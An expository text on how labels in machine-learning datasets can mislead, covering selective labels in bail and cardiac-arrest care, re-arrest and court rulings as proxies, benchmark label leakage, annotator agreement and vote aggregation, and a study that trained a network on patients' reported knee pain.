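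Even "released" can cover several decisions. As Liu and colleagues describe, a US judge can free a defendant without conditions, require supervision or set a bail amount. If supervision prevents crime, supervised people will look low-risk in the data, and a court that relies on those data may stop supervising them. Developers therefore need to know which kind of release each person got.

Sometimes a decision means that the outcome can never be known. Many people whose hearts have stopped reach hospital alive but in a coma, and their doctors and families have to decide how long to continue life support. If they withdraw it, the patient dies and nobody learns whether that patient would have woken up. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 such patients. For 1,429 of them (57%),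 a decision to limit treatment or a further medical crisis, such as organ failure, had made the outcome unknowable.

Researchers have often labelled deaths that followed the withdrawal of life support as failures to recover. A model trained on such labels mostly learns when doctors used to withdraw life support. It could also make its own errors harder to notice. If a pessimistic prediction leads a family to withdraw life support and the patient dies, the death goes into the next training set and makes the prediction look correct, even if it was wrong.

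### Re-arrest as a label for offending

The "oracle test", a thought experiment that Guerdan and colleagues recommend, helps to separate faults in a label from faults in a model. Developers imagine a model that predicts the label perfectly and ask what would still worry them. A perfect predictor of re-arrest would still miss everyone who commits a crime and is never arrested for it. Usually someone has to report a crime and the police have to find a suspect before they can make an arrest.

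US figures for 2025 give a rough idea of how many crimes police never record and how many never lead to an arrest. Truman and Tapp (2026), in *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*, report the results of a government survey that asks people about crimes they suffered, whether or not they told the police. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) estimates how many crimes police recorded and how many arrests they made.

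| Type of crime in 2025 | Crimes in the survey | Crimes recorded by police | Arrests | Arrests per 100 crimes in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent, without simple assault | 2.16 million | 1.12 million | 0.41 million | 19 |
| Property, without vandalism | 13.7 million | 5.25 million | 0.87 million | 6 |

The last column is only a ratio of two national totals. The survey leaves out homicides, victims under 12 and thefts from businesses, while the police figures include them. One crime can also lead to several arrests, sometimes of the wrong person. The true share of property crimes that lead to an arrest is probably below 6%, because the arrest figures include shoplifting and the survey doesn't.

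The gap also depends heavily on the kind of crime. Tapp and Coen (2025), in *Criminal Victimization, 2024*, found that victims or others reported 48% of violent crimes and 30% of property crimes to the police. They reported 75% of car thefts but only 25% of most other household thefts. Some victims did not report a crime because they feared reprisal, and others because they thought it too trivial or expected the police to do nothing. Of the crimes that police knew about in 2025, the FBI counts 47% of violent crimes and 17% of property crimes as cleared. These include some cases in which the police identified a suspect but could not make an arrest, for instance because the suspect had died.

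The survey's estimates also depend on its sample size and its questions, though. The share of robberies reported to the police appeared to rise from 42% in 2023 to 73% in 2024, and the share for rape and sexual assault appeared to fall from 46% to 24%. These 2024 figures come from only half the survey's normal sample, so a single year's result for one type of crime isn't very reliable. The other half of the sample answered a redesigned questionnaire. The old questions gave an estimate of 6.7 million violent crimes in 2024, and the new ones gave 8.2 million. Because households were randomly assigned to one version or the other, most of the difference probably comes from the questions.

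A re-arrest label records whether a person was arrested again at any point in a period, so it also depends on how often they offend. Suppose each theft independently carries a 6% chance of arrest. Someone who steals once has a 6% chance of getting the label, while someone who steals ten times has a chance of $1-0.94^{10}$, or 46%. Re-arrest is therefore a much better label for frequent offending than for whether someone reoffends at all.

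Fogliato and colleagues also found low arrest rates in places with many Black offenders, and they offer two explanations. Police may put less effort into less serious violence when the victims are Black, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data don't cover cooperation with the police, so they can't show which explanation is right. Fogliato and colleagues also warn that scores trained on arrests can severely underestimate the risk from sex offenders, because so few rapes lead to an arrest. Such uneven detection can also change whom a model ranks as most dangerous.

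They conclude that police data alone can't correct for any of this. Unreported crimes are missing, and some agencies may not submit incidents that led to no arrest. The files also don't identify offenders, so nobody can use them to count how many crimes one person committed between arrests.

### Court rulings as labels

A court's ruling is the target itself for a lawyer who wants to predict what the court will decide, but it is a proxy for someone who wants to know whether a government violated a person's rights. The judges may have lacked evidence or made a mistake, and the law may have changed since.

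Much of the early work on predicting rulings used cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that a state has broken the European Convention on Human Rights. O'Sullivan and Beel (2019), in *Predicting the Outcome of Judicial Decisions made by the European Court of Human Rights*, list three earlier studies that reported accuracies of roughly 75% to 80%. None had tested its models on a realistic mix of outcomes. O'Sullivan and Beel ran that test for 12 articles of the Convention, and their models were right 69% of the time. Always guessing the more common past outcome was right 87% of the time, largely because the court usually finds a violation. For Article 6, the right to a fair trial, it had found one in 91% of past judgments. The comparison puts the models at some disadvantage, because O'Sullivan and Beel trained them on equal numbers of violations and non-violations.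 Still, it shows that the earlier accuracies were little help in predicting how such models would perform on new cases.

These judgments are also selective labels. O'Sullivan and Beel hoped a model could help the court with its backlog by picking out likely violations from the more than 50,000 applications it received each year. But the court rules many applications inadmissible, and those never reach a judgment on whether there was a violation, so a model trained on judgments has no labels for them. The 91% rate therefore can't be applied to a new application.

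The inputs may also reflect the outcome. O'Sullivan and Beel removed the sections on the law and the verdict, but the facts they kept came from the same final document. *Incorporating Precedents for Legal Judgement Prediction on European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2024) acknowledges that courts typically don't finalise these facts until they know the outcome, which makes the task "retrospective classification rather than prediction". For instance, a judge who has decided that a detention was unlawful may describe its length and conditions in more detail. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) still asks language models to forecast, from a summary of the facts, whether the court found a violation of the right to free expression. A fairer test would use only documents written before the ruling, such as those the court produces when it notifies a government of a complaint.

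Some legal benchmarks leak the label more directly. Courts publish decisions in online registries with labels such as the type of court or the form of the document, and benchmark developers can use these labels for free. In *Multi-Legal-Bench*, Ovcharov (2026) tested how often the text contains the answer. A keyword scan reads the first 1,500 characters and picks the longest label name it finds, or the most common label if it finds none. In a Dutch task with two kinds of document, rulings and advisory opinions, the scan got 96% right, while always choosing the more common kind would have got 50%.

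Ovcharov then masked the label names and gave the same documents to nine language models. On the Dutch task, the scan fell to 51% and one model fell from almost 100% to 52%. Eight of the models lost accuracy on most of the six tasks that leaked, but the ninth, Claude Sonnet 5, lost almost none. A leak therefore doesn't prove that a given model relied on it, but it makes models hard to compare. The best and worst models on the Dutch task were 0.6 percentage points apart before masking and 47.6 afterwards.

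These leaks concern the form of the document and the type of court, not who won. For French decisions, Ovcharov also asked models to predict the outcome from the facts alone, with the ruling removed. The keyword scan did no better than always choosing the most common outcome, at 32%, and the models scored between about 30% and 44%. That rules out an answer printed in the text, but a keyword scan can't detect whether a judge wrote the facts with the outcome in mind. The scores are low partly because most of these decisions came from France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, which reviews how lower courts applied the law, so the facts do less to determine the outcome.

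Registry labels can also be poor. In the French task on document form, the registry labelled 165 decisions "other", although most were ordinary judgments of the highest court. Every model scored below 3% on them. A developer who looked only at the overall score would have blamed the models for a fault in the registry's categories.

### What each remedy assumes

If developers make no assumptions about the missing cases, they can give only a range. In the bail example, anywhere from none to all of the 500 detained people might have reoffended if released, so the true rate for the 1,000 defendants lies between 7% and 57%. That range is correct but too wide to be very useful. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also finds that only partial answers are possible when judges may have information that the file lacks.

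To get a single number, developers need two assumptions. The first is that among people with the same file, the decision was unrelated to the outcome they would have had if released. The second is that every kind of person had some chance of release. Developers can then give more weight to released people who resemble those the judge usually detained. The first assumption is false in the bail example, but developers could not have learned this from the file because it lacks the information that would show it.

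#### Comparing decision-makers

If a court assigns cases by rota, each judge gets a similar mix of defendants, even in traits that nobody recorded. Shen and colleagues describe a 2017 method that uses the differences between such decision-makers to evaluate a model without guessing every missing outcome.

Suppose a second, more lenient judge gets another 1,000 defendants with the same mix and releases 490 of the lower-risk kind and 410 of the higher-risk kind. Of these 900 people, 254 reoffend. Only 100 outcomes are missing, so the reoffending rate for all 1,000 must lie between 25.4% and 35.4%. Since the first judge's defendants were similar, this range applies to them too, and it is much narrower than 7% to 57%.

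This works only if the rota is close to random. If one judge handles all the drug cases, the groups differ and the comparison fails. At least one judge also has to be lenient, because two judges who both release half of their defendants would leave the range as wide as before. The judges must also affect reoffending only through the decision to release. If the lenient judge also orders more supervision, the figures will reflect the supervision as well.

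#### Correcting errors in the outcome

When a label exists but is often wrong, developers can correct for the errors if they know how common they are. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, point out that the error rates can depend on the decision made about a person. In one of their examples, a patient who isn't enrolled in a care programme has a heart attack that nobody diagnoses. If the same patient had been enrolled, they would have avoided the heart attack but been wrongly diagnosed with one.

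For decision $t$, let $\alpha_t$ be the false positive rate, the share of people without the condition whom the label marks as having it. Let $\beta_t$ be the false negative rate, the share of people with the condition whom the label misses. If a person with file $x$ has a true probability $\eta^*_t(x)$ of having the condition, the probability of a positive label is

$$\eta_t(x) = (1-\beta_t)\,\eta^*_t(x) + \alpha_t\,\bigl(1-\eta^*_t(x)\bigr).$$

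Solving for the true probability gives

$$\eta^*_t(x) = \frac{\eta_t(x)-\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t-\beta_t}.$$

Guerdan and colleagues calculated these rates for the health-care algorithm that used cost as a label for need. Among patients outside the care programme, high cost had a false positive rate of 0.37 and a false negative rate of 0.39. Among enrolled patients, the rates were 0.64 and 0.13, probably because closer supervision raises costs even for people who don't need much care.

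Correcting with the wrong rates can give a probability above 100%. An enrolled patient with a 50% chance of high need has a 75.5% chance of high cost. Correcting that figure with the enrolled patients' rates recovers the 50%, but using the whole population's rates, 0.37 and 0.38, gives 154%. The correction also magnifies small errors because, with rates like these, it divides by about 0.24. An error of one percentage point in the predicted chance of high cost therefore becomes an error of about four points in the chance of high need.

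Guerdan and colleagues build the correction into training and weight the patients who received a given decision so that they resemble all patients. Their method relies on the same two assumptions as before, that the file contains everything relevant and that every kind of patient had some chance of receiving each decision. It also assumes that each patient's recorded outcome is the result of the decision that patient actually received.

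The basic method also assumes that error rates are the same for all patients who received the same decision. That is doubtful for health-care cost, since Black patients cost less than equally sick White patients. Guerdan and colleagues say that developers can combine their method with others that allow the rates to vary. If the rates are unknown, developers can estimate them from extreme cases. The share of patients with high costs in a group that almost certainly has no serious needs estimates the false positive rate, and the share with low costs in a group that almost certainly has serious needs estimates the false negative rate.

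In experiments on partly simulated data from randomised trials, correcting only the labels or only the effect of treatment left serious errors. This is good evidence that the two problems need fixing together, but weaker evidence that the method would work in a real hospital, where nobody can check the assumed pattern of errors against the truth.

#### Following up the missing cases

Developers can also try to find out what happened in the cases without labels. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* distinguishes between types of missing label, and whether developers can recover a label depends on its type. Some missing labels exist but are hidden. For example, a patient never tested for coeliac disease either has it or doesn't, so a hospital could test some of these patients. They must be chosen at random, and most must agree to the test, because those who volunteer may differ from those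 who refuse.

Other labels never exist. A rejected loan applicant has neither repaid the loan nor defaulted on it, so there is no outcome to find. A bank could learn some of the missing outcomes by lending to a few rejected applicants at random, but doctors can't decide at random who stays on life support.

For these cases, the remaining option is to ask experts what would have happened. In the study of cardiac arrest, three to five experts read a summary of each patient whose outcome was unknown. They estimated the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and left hospital alive if life support had continued, choosing from seven categories from no chance to more likely than not. Shen and colleagues then compared models on these patients and on those with known outcomes. Models that were about equally good at ranking the patients with known outcomes could give quite different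 probabilities for the others. Training a model to agree more closely with the experts generally made it less accurate on the known outcomes, a trade-off that a test on known outcomes alone would not have shown.

This assumes that the experts' estimates are close to what would have happened, which nobody can verify for a patient who has died. If doctors in general are too pessimistic about coma, the experts may well share the pessimism that led their colleagues to withdraw treatment. Shen and colleagues therefore treat the estimates as imperfect evidence of what experts believe, not as ground truth. A hospital could partly check this assumption by including summaries of patients whose outcomes it knows, without telling the experts which ones they are. If the experts gave low odds of waking to many patients who woke up, their estimates for the others would probably also be too low.

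## Combining the judgements of several annotators into one label

Shen and colleagues asked several experts about each cardiac arrest patient because one person's estimate is weak evidence. Most annotation projects also collect several judgements of each item. They write guidelines and choose annotators first, then collect the judgements, measure how well the annotators agree, and combine the answers into one label. A different choice at any of these steps can change the label, even if every annotator is careful.

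### Guidelines and annotators

Guidelines tell annotators what each label means and how to handle awkward cases, but many are poor. Ruan and colleagues analysed the guidelines that language researchers give to people who evaluate their systems (cited in *Thomson*, a 2026 technical report on language models). They found at least one flaw in 77% of them, such as an ambiguous definition, an unclear rating scale or no advice on edge cases.

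Good guidelines probably help. *On the Subjectivity of Emotions in Software Projects* (2022) compared existing labels for the tone of programmers' messages with the judgements of new participants. The participants had no guidelines, yet their median answer usually matched labels made with guidelines better than labels made without them. But the two sets of labels came from separate datasets, and one may have had easier messages.

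The choice of annotators depends partly on money. A short course from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2026) describes crowdworkers as fast and cheap but variable, and domain experts as good but scarce and expensive. The choice also affects the answers. Arzberger et al. (2026) object that projects treat annotators as interchangeable even when asking them whether a text is fair, which people judge partly from their own history. Some projects therefore recruit people who have lived through what the records describe.

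Annotators should first work alone. For *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), two experts labelled items in random order without seeing the existing label or a language model's answer. According to AAPOR's course, people tend to accept labels a machine suggests. If three annotators accept the same wrong suggestion, their votes are not three independent judgements.

### How definitions change during the work

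Teams do not always settle their definitions before they start labelling. In *Designing Ground Truth and the Social Life of Labels*, Muller, Wolf and colleagues (2021) studied labelling teams that included domain experts and found three ways of working, which they call principled, iterative and improvisational. As Guerdan and colleagues summarise them in *Measurement as Bricolage*, principled teams wrote their guidelines before labelling anything, iterative teams revised them as they went, and improvisational teams treated labelling as open-ended. Muller and colleagues interviewed fifteen data scientists, which is enough to show that teams negotiate labels during the work but not how often.

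Annotators negotiated the labels in *CIVICS* (2024), a dataset of statements about social values. One statement called for international initiatives against "new LGBTphobic legislation". Two annotators labelled it "anti-discrimination", while a third added "sexuality equality" and "gender inclusivity". Some annotators were using a label only when a matching keyword appeared in the text, while others were using every label that seemed relevant. They met, agreed to include all relevant labels, and added new ones they had missed, such as "right to housing". They kept refining the definitions after the meeting.

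*CrossRE* (2022), a dataset of relations between the people and things named in a text, went through seven rounds of annotation, which took close to five months of nearly full-time work. At first, the annotators could invent a relation when none of the existing ones fitted.

Some problems only appear when people try to label real cases, so even a careful team may have to change its guidelines partway through. Labels made before a change follow the old definition. Unless the team redoes them, or at least records which version of the guidelines each label followed, the dataset will mix two definitions under one name.

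### Measuring agreement

Suppose two annotators, A and B, each decide whether the same 100 comments are toxic.

| | B: toxic | B: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: toxic | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| A: not toxic | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

They agree on 90 comments, which sounds impressive. But most comments aren't toxic, so they would often agree even if they weren't reading. If each had called a random 15% of comments toxic, they would have agreed on $0.15^2+0.85^2$, or 74.5%, on average. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. With $p_o$ as the observed agreement and $p_e$ as the agreement expected by chance,

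$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.90-0.745}{1-0.745}=0.61.$$

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If A and B had each called half of the comments toxic and still agreed on 90, kappa would have been 0.80. Kappa depends on how common each label is as well as on how often the annotators agree, so a fixed cut-off for "good" agreement can mislead.

Researchers often report kappa as evidence that their labels are reliable. For *Identifying Emergent Leadership in OSS Projects Based on Communication Styles* (2022), three researchers labelled software developers' comments for signs of leadership. Their average kappa was 0.75, which they called "substantial agreement". They then discussed their answers and used the merged labels as ground truth. They were right to measure agreement before the discussion, since people who have just settled their differences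 will agree almost by definition.

A high kappa doesn't show that the labels are valid. Fortuna, Domínguez and colleagues (2022), in *Directions for NLP Practices Applied to Online Hate Speech Detection*, imagine three annotators who all agree that cats are better than dogs. Their perfect agreement shows only what they prefer. Annotators can also agree on a question that has a right answer and still be wrong. If every annotator judges hatefulness by whether a comment contains a swear word, they will agree perfectly and all miss politely worded hatred. An audit sample, a random subset that someone relabels more carefully, would give better evidence of validity.

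Kappa also can't show who is right when annotators differ. For *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4* (2024), a biomedical expert and a computer scientist labelled the same 200 research abstracts, with a kappa of 0.788. The team used the biomedical expert's labels as the gold standard, which was sensible because of the expert's knowledge of the subject, but kappa doesn't measure that knowledge.

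### Majority vote and weighted votes

The simplest way to combine answers is a majority vote, which counts everyone equally. This works well if the annotators are about equally good. Suppose instead that two annotators who are each right 60% of the time say a comment breaks a forum's rules, and a third who is right 90% of the time says it doesn't. Assume that half of all comments break the rules, that the annotators make their mistakes independently, and that each is equally accurate on both kinds of comment.

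If the true answer is yes, the chance of getting these three votes is $0.6\times0.6\times0.1=0.036$. If it is no, the chance is $0.4\times0.4\times0.9=0.144$. The probability of yes is therefore

$$\frac{0.036}{0.036+0.144}=0.20.$$

The majority answer is yes, but the probability that yes is correct is only 20%. Over many comments, a majority vote among these three people would be right 79% of the time, while the best annotator alone would be right 90% of the time. Outweighing the best annotator would take six of the weaker ones, all agreeing. The probability also depends on the prior. If 80% of comments broke the rules, the same three votes would make yes and no equally likely.

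Projects rarely know these percentages in advance. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating them from the votes alone. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, describe it as estimating the true labels and the annotators' reliability together. It runs in a loop:

1. Start with a guess at each item's true answer, usually from the votes.
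2. Treat the guesses as correct, and estimate how common each answer is and how often each annotator gives each answer when a particular one is true.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each answer for every item.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

The third step is the calculation from the example in a more general form. Let $p_k$ be how common answer $k$ is, and let $\pi^{(i)}_{k\ell}$ be the chance that annotator $i$ answers $\ell$ when the truth is $k$. If annotator $i$ gave item $j$ the answer $y_{ij}$, then

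$$P(\text{truth}_j=k\mid\text{votes})=\frac{p_k\prod_i \pi^{(i)}_{k,\,y_{ij}}}{\sum_m p_m\prod_i \pi^{(i)}_{m,\,y_{ij}}}.$$

The method gives each annotator separate error rates for each true answer, so it can distinguish someone who says yes too readily from someone who answers carelessly. A later model called GLAD also estimates how hard each item is.

Dawid and Skene's method is better than a majority vote when annotators differ a lot in skill and each has labelled enough items to reveal it. But it estimates each annotator's reliability from how well their labels agree with the others'. Suppose two annotators judge comments by swear words alone and a third reads the whole comment. The first two will often agree, so the method will probably rate them as reliable and give less weight to the third, who is doing the job properly. Checking the annotators against items with trustworthy answers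 would catch this, if the project has any.

Both methods also assume that each item has one true answer.

### Five people and one comment

*GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020) collected about 58,000 Reddit comments and asked people which of 27 emotions, if any, the writer of each had expressed. Three people rated each comment and could choose more than one emotion. If no two of them chose the same emotion, two more people rated the comment. Before training a model, the team removed from each comment any emotion that only one rater had chosen, which left about 93% of the comments with at least one label.

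In *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?*, Kucharski discusses the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!", which five raters labelled by emotion. One rater chose excitement and joy, another chose approval and relief, a third chose admiration, a fourth chose gratitude, and the fifth chose approval and desire. Only approval came up twice, so the dataset stores the comment as "approval", which three of the five raters had not chosen. If the team had required a majority for each emotion, the comment would have had no label.

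Even the match on approval could easily be a coincidence. The comment had five raters, so the first three must not have agreed on any label. All five chose from the 12 positive emotions in GoEmotions. If the last two had picked at random from those 12, they would have produced more than one match on average.

The comment may have no single true label. The team had asked what the writer expressed, so in principle the writer could say which label is right, but someone who has waited since September may well feel relieved, excited and grateful all at once. The raters also didn't know who wrote the comment or which forum it came from. *Emo Pillars* (2025) cites a finding by Yang and colleagues that more emotions fit these comments when the context is missing. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from missing information, which neither more raters nor Dawid and Skene's method could supply.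 If the method chose approval as the one true label, it would count gratitude as an error, even though gratitude is a reasonable reading.

Kucharski chose this comment because people disagreed about it, so it isn't typical. At least two raters chose the same emotion for 94% of the comments, though three or more did so for only 31%. Agreement was highest for gratitude, admiration and amusement, and lowest for grief and nervousness. Demszky and colleagues found that emotions with telltale words, such as "thanks" for gratitude, tended to have the highest agreement. A single label is easier to defend for those emotions, although raters might all mistake a sarcastic "thanks a lot" for gratitude.

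Individual raters were generally poor at matching the stored labels. Kucharski compared each rater with the consensus and found that the team's model predicted the consensus better than 87% of them did. The team had trained the model to reproduce the output of its combining rule, whereas the raters were trying to work out what a stranger felt, so the result doesn't mean the model understands emotions better than people do.

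### Keeping the disagreement or choosing one answer

Kucharski could check all this only because Demszky and colleagues had released every rater's answers. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) wants releasing them to be normal practice. Plank uses "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators, as opposed to errors such as slips of attention. She considers the word "disagreement" misleading because it suggests that the answers can't all be right.

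Plank accepts a majority vote for questions on which people largely agree, such as whether a picture contains a bird. It makes much less sense for deciding whether a comment is toxic or what an indirect reply means. Plank cites a study that found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data. If a dataset stores only the winning answer, a 3–2 split looks the same as a 5–0 one, and a model has no way to learn which cases divide people. Some researchers drop the disputed items instead, but that wastes data and can make models worse. Plank recommends publishing each annotator's labels and information about the annotators, and points to methods that train models on "soft labels", which record how the votes split.

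*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of research from 2020 to 2025, also criticises the habit of treating disagreement as noise. Some disagreement is noise, however. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, the two experts labelled their items separately, then discussed the ones they disagreed on and resolved nearly all of them. In 69% of the changes, the new label marked a contradiction in the text, which suggests that one expert had missed it the first time. People sometimes give way in a discussion just to be agreeable, so these changes probably overstate how much of the disagreement was error. Still, one reader can point out a missed contradiction to another. Plank acknowledges that separating errors from real variation is an unsolved problem.

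Soft labels are also imprecise when only a few people vote. If two out of five annotators call a comment toxic, the estimated share of similar annotators who would do so is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 85%. Five votes can show that people disagree, but they are too few to show how people are divided.

The best argument for a single label is that someone often has to act. A moderator, for example, must either remove a comment or leave it up. If a forum has a written rule, its users can reasonably expect one answer about whether a comment breaks it, with a reason they can appeal against. Kucharski suggests two honest ways to get a single label. A project can name an expert and try to reproduce that person's judgement, or it can make the consensus itself the target. The second approach has a precedent in finance, where traders put a lot of effort into predicting LIBOR,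 an average of banks' estimates that was for many years a leading interest rate.

However, a single action doesn't require a single stored label. Suppose a forum's moderators consider leaving up a toxic comment three times as bad as removing a harmless one. They should then remove any comment with more than a 25% chance of being toxic. If they use the share of votes as a rough estimate of that chance, they will remove a comment that two out of five annotators called toxic. If the dataset had stored only the majority answer, "not toxic", the comment would have stayed up. It is usually better to keep the votes and combine them at the point of decision, because they can't be recovered from a single label.

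### Separating the sources of disagreement

Researchers who keep each annotator's vote still need to know how much of the disagreement is error. Chew and colleagues offer a statistical framework for this, adapted from survey research and psychological testing. It has five terms and treats each label as a measurement that reflects the property of interest, the person judging it and the circumstances.

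| Term | What it stands for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $\mu_j$ | The property of interest, or true answer, for item $j$ | Whether a medical claim is true |
| $\delta_{ij}$ | How annotator $i$'s settled reading of the item differs from the shared one | One person always finds "You're being ridiculous" offensive, and another never does |
| $\beta_j$ | How hard the item is for everyone | "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" |
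| $\rho_i$ | The annotator's lasting tendencies | Someone without medical training keeps misjudging health claims |
| $\sigma_{ijt}$ | Passing circumstances on occasion $t$ | The annotator is tired |

The simpler version assumes one shared truth and leaves out $\delta_{ij}$. An annotator's tendency to label an item correctly is then

$$a_{ijt}=\mu_j+\beta_j+\rho_i+\sigma_{ijt},$$

and a standard S-shaped curve converts this number into a probability. The other version replaces $\mu_j$ with $\mu_j+\delta_{ij}$, so that each annotator can have a different truth. In both versions, $\mu_j$ and $\beta_j$ belong to the item alone, so ordinary votes can't separate them. Chew and colleagues needed data with some other evidence about the right answer.

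Chew and colleagues used VariErr, a dataset of 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators decided whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their answers in writing. Two months later the same four judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without knowing whose it was. Chew and colleagues treated the label with the most approvals as the shared truth. For the individual version, they counted a label as an error if the annotator who gave it later rejected the explanation. A third model predicted whether one annotator, as judge, would accept another's answer.

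The table shows how much the results varied between items and between people. The figures are standard deviations on the log-odds scale, so a larger number means more variation from that source.

| What the model predicts | Between items | Between people | Other variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A label differs from the shared truth | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.22 between "trials" |
| Annotators reject their own explanation | 0.05 | 1.19 | Not estimated |
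| A judge accepts an answer | 0.97 | 0.13 for authors, 1.08 for judges | 0.48 between author–judge pairs |

Under the shared-truth definition, the odds of an error were about nine times higher on ambiguous items, which for a typical annotator means an error rate of roughly 35% instead of 6%. This result is partly circular, because Chew and colleagues called an item ambiguous if the annotators had accepted more than one label for it. Features of the text itself, such as sentence length, explained almost nothing. But under the individual definition, people were somewhat less likely to reject their own answers on ambiguous items. They apparently still found their own readings coherent when others disagreed.

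Chew and colleagues conclude that the task fits individual truths better than a single shared one, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest. Their test for individual truths requires the variation between authors and between author–judge pairs to be much larger than the variation between items. In the third model it was smaller. The judges were the largest source of variation, but a judge who rejects more answers may simply be stricter, without having a different idea of the truth. Similarly, the large differences in how often people rejected their own explanations could mean that some are more self-critical. The test for a single shared truth also fails, because the judges varied so much, so the task seems to fit a mixture of the two best. With only four annotators, any estimate of how much people vary is very uncertain.

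The 0.22 figure for passing circumstances is weaker still. Its two "trials" were two ways of scoring the same judgement, one of which took the explanation into account, rather than two labelling sessions, so it can't show how much tiredness or distraction matters. Chew and colleagues also concede that the pairs who tended to accept each other's answers might share a bad shortcut, such as relying on how many words the two sentences have in common.

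The framework is more useful for planning how to collect labels than for judging this dataset. Clearer guidelines help with hard items, practice rounds with feedback help with annotators' lasting tendencies, and shorter sessions help with tiredness. To find out which of these it needs, a project team can have the same annotators label some items twice, a few weeks apart. If annotators contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other, most of the disagreement is noise, and collecting more votes will help. If each annotator is consistent but they still differ from each other, more votes will only measure the split more precisely, and somebody has to decide whose reading the label should follow.

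## Adding what the people described in the records know

The person a record describes is often the best one to ask. Patients know how much their knees hurt, and members of a community know what a phrase means when they use it with each other. Datasets usually lack this knowledge because the institutions that keep the records didn't need it for their own work.

### Why more of the same records don't help

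A criminal record can show that someone carried drugs without showing that a partner had threatened them. The text of an insult on a forum doesn't show whether it is an old joke between friends.

More records of missed appointments won't show which patients chose not to come and which couldn't. A model trained on 100,000 records instead of 1,000 will predict missed appointments more accurately, but the records would look the same whether 10% or 90% of the patients who missed them had wanted to come. Other columns, such as the distance to the clinic, may suggest a reason, but the clinic can't check that reason without asking some of the patients.

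Annotators can't supply the missing knowledge if they lack it too. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of hate speech in which annotators' judgements changed when they learned the writer's probable race or dialect. It also describes image labellers in Venezuela whose apparent errors came from translation. Some Spanish words cover a slightly different set of objects from their English equivalents, so hiring more labellers with the same instructions would have produced more of the same errors.

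### Training a network on the pain that patients report

Knee osteoarthritis, a disease in which the joint breaks down, affects about one in ten Americans over 60. Radiologists grade its severity on X-rays from 0 to 4, using a scale that researchers developed decades ago in White British populations. Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or from something inside it that the grade misses. The source of the pain affects treatment, since surgery can only help with causes inside the knee.

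In January 2021, five researchers from US universities and Microsoft published a test of these explanations. They used data from a publicly funded study of 4,172 people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it, with 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit. Patients had answered questions about pain during activities such as straightening the knee, and their answers gave a score from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more pain. The team trained a neural network on 2,877 of the patients to predict this score from the X-ray, and tested it on the other 1,295. The patient's own report thus replaced the usual label for such an X-ray, the radiologist's grade.

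To see how much of the racial gap in pain each measure of severity could account for, they fitted

$$\text{pain score}=a+b\,g+c\,s,$$

where $g$ is 1 for a Black patient and 0 for anyone else, and $s$ is the severity of the disease. The size of $b$ is the gap that remains between patients with equally severe disease. The team did the same for patients with incomes below $50,000 and for those without a college degree.

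| Gap in pain score | Unadjusted | Adjusted for the grade | Adjusted for the network's score | Share the grade accounts for | Share the network's score accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 9% | 43% |
| Income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 16% | 32% |
| Education | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8% | 30% |

For race, the 95% confidence intervals are 3% to 16% for the grade and 33% to 56% for the network, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. The X-rays evidently contain information about pain that the grade leaves out. More than half of the racial gap remains unexplained and could come from causes outside the knee or from damage that an X-ray doesn't show.

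The team also trained the same kind of network to predict the radiologists' grades, and its predictions accounted for 87% of the variation in them. Training on more X-rays with that label would have made the network match the grades more closely, but it would still have missed whatever the grades leave out.

#### Whether the network had learned race

A network that could recognise a patient's race from an X-ray might predict more pain for Black patients without finding anything wrong with their knees. To check this, the team adjusted for race, income and education. The network's score still predicted pain, and its coefficient fell only from 0.94 to 0.83. The score also predicted pain better than the grade did within each racial, income and education group. These results show that the network had learned more than race, but it may still have used race, and any such use would have inflated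 the 43%.

Another of the team's experiments gives better evidence on this point. They retrained the network without any Black patients and compared it with networks trained on equally large but diverse sets of patients. The network trained without Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, while the others averaged 4.9 times. It couldn't have learned from its training data that Black patients report more pain, so at least part of the improvement over the grade probably reflects real features of the knee. The team plausibly attributes the rest to the diversity of the training data, but the networks trained on Black patients could also have learned to associate race with pain.

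The network kept its advantage when the team sorted its scores into five bins like the grade's, so the advantage didn't come from a finer scale. The binned scores matched the grade only 49% of the time. When the team trained the network on four of the study's five sites and tested it on the fifth, its score accounted for an average of 31% of the racial gap and the grade for 7%. All five sites belonged to the same project, though, so a replication on different patients would be stronger evidence, and the team called for one.

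#### What the score can't yet do

The network's score explained only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade. That is enough to study differences between groups, but too little to make the score a good guide to any one person's pain. Heat maps showed that the network relied mostly on the joint, but the team couldn't identify which features it was using.

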